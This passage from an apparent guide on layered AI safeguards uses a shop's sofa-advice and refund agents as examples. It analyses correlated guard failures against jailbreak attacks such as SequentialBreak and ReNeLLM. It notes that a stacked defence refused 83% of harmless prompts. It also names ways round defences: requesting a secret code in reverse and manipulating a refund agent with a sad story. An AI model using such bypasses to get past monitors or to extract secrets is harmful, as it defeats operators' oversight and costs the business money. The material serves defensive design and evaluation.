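Rewriting can also leave the shop with records that don't match what customers wrote. If the log holds only the rewritten text, staff can't tell whether the customer's message, the rewriter or the target model caused a wrong refund. In a dispute, the shop could quote words the customer never used. It should store the original message, the rewrite and which version of the rewriter produced it, although this means keeping more personal data.

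### When a second layer helps

The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that their failure rates multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reaches a failure probability of one in ten billion this way, but it assumes that every technique fails independently, and real safeguards may fail on the same attacks.

Suppose two guards each let through 10% of attack messages. If p₁ and p₂ are their failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share of messages that get past both is:

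P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

| Correlation between failures | Attacks past both guards, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (same failures) | 100 |

If the two guards' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second guard still stops almost half of the attacks the first one misses, but more than five times as many get through both as would with independent guards. Correlation reduces false refusals, however. If each guard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, the pair blocks about 4% when the errors are independent and 2% when both guards block the same messages.

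In Luo and Han's results, combining input and output guards helped in some cases but not others. Against SequentialBreak on Vicuna, two input guards alone let through 19% of goals, and three output guards alone let through 53%. If the two layers failed independently, multiplying these rates would give about 10% for the full stack. The measured rate was 19%, so the output guards added no protection beyond the input guards. Against ReNeLLM, the input guards alone let through 48%, the output guards alone 4%, and the full stack 1%. These rates allow many attempts per goal, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate.

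*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "failing together". Two defences may be vulnerable on the same harmful goals when the attacker writes a new prompt for each defence. They may both miss the same message, which is the case the formula describes. Or an attacker may beat the whole stack, which is the case an operator faces. A result for one of these cases doesn't establish the others.

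The study tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B. Some goals are easy to achieve whatever the defence, so checking whether two safeguards fail on the same goals requires a baseline. Two separate runs of the same attack on the undefended model succeeded on similar goals, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had clearly more correlated failures than that, so the study doesn't show that any two share a weakness beyond some goals being easy. It also doesn't support the assumption that safeguards fail independently.

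Of the seven layers, only the guard model had a large effect, cutting the success rate of an evolving attack from 74% to 3%. Voting over altered copies cut it to 65%, and the other five layers, including a prompt that encourages refusal, had no detectable effect. When a language model wrote the attacks, with a thirtieth of the search budget, the guard let through 19% of them. The full stack declined 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted from testing its layers separately.

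Layered defences can even stop each other from working. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' memory, nesting four defences cut one of them off from the stored data, and it failed on every question. That fault caused a visible crash, but one that caused no crash could have been mistaken for a valid result. Operators therefore have to test the combined system on both attacks and ordinary messages.

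### An agent that only answers questions

Suppose the furniture shop has one agent that gives advice about sofas and has no tools. It can do damage only through its replies, so an input guard and an output guard cover the main points. Both should read the customer's original message, because a rewrite may have removed evidence of an attack.

Trained guards detect generally harmful content and may well miss an invented discount or a rude haiku about the shop, so a reminder that names the shop's own rules could prevent failures that the guards miss. The shop can also use an ordinary program to search every reply for the staff discount code. A customer can't talk the program out of this check, but could get round it by asking for the code in reverse. A paraphraser would add a model call and probably give little protection against fluent attacks.

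### An agent that can issue refunds

The shop's other agent can send money, so the most important check comes between the model's proposed refund and its execution. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how well such checks combine, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked:

| Checks on the proposed action | Missed, if independent | Missed, measured |
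|---|---|---|
| Two model judges, each missing 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules missing 13.4%, and one model judge missing 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' failures have a correlation of about 0.43, close to the middle row of the worked example. The rules and the judge failed almost independently, probably because they work differently. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

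The percentages may not apply to refunds, because nobody adapted attacks to these checks and the actions were mostly technical, such as running commands. The rules were also text patterns, which an attacker can learn to avoid, and they missed 52.9% on an unfamiliar set of actions.

The shop can write stronger rules by checking each proposed refund against its own database. A sad story about a broken lamp that misleads the agent may well mislead a second model acting as a judge, but the database check doesn't use the story as input.

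Since the database doesn't show who broke the lamp, the shop could also cap automatic refunds at £50 per customer per year and send larger or doubtful claims to staff. A customer who fools every model then gets at most £50 a year, provided the shop can stop people from opening extra accounts.
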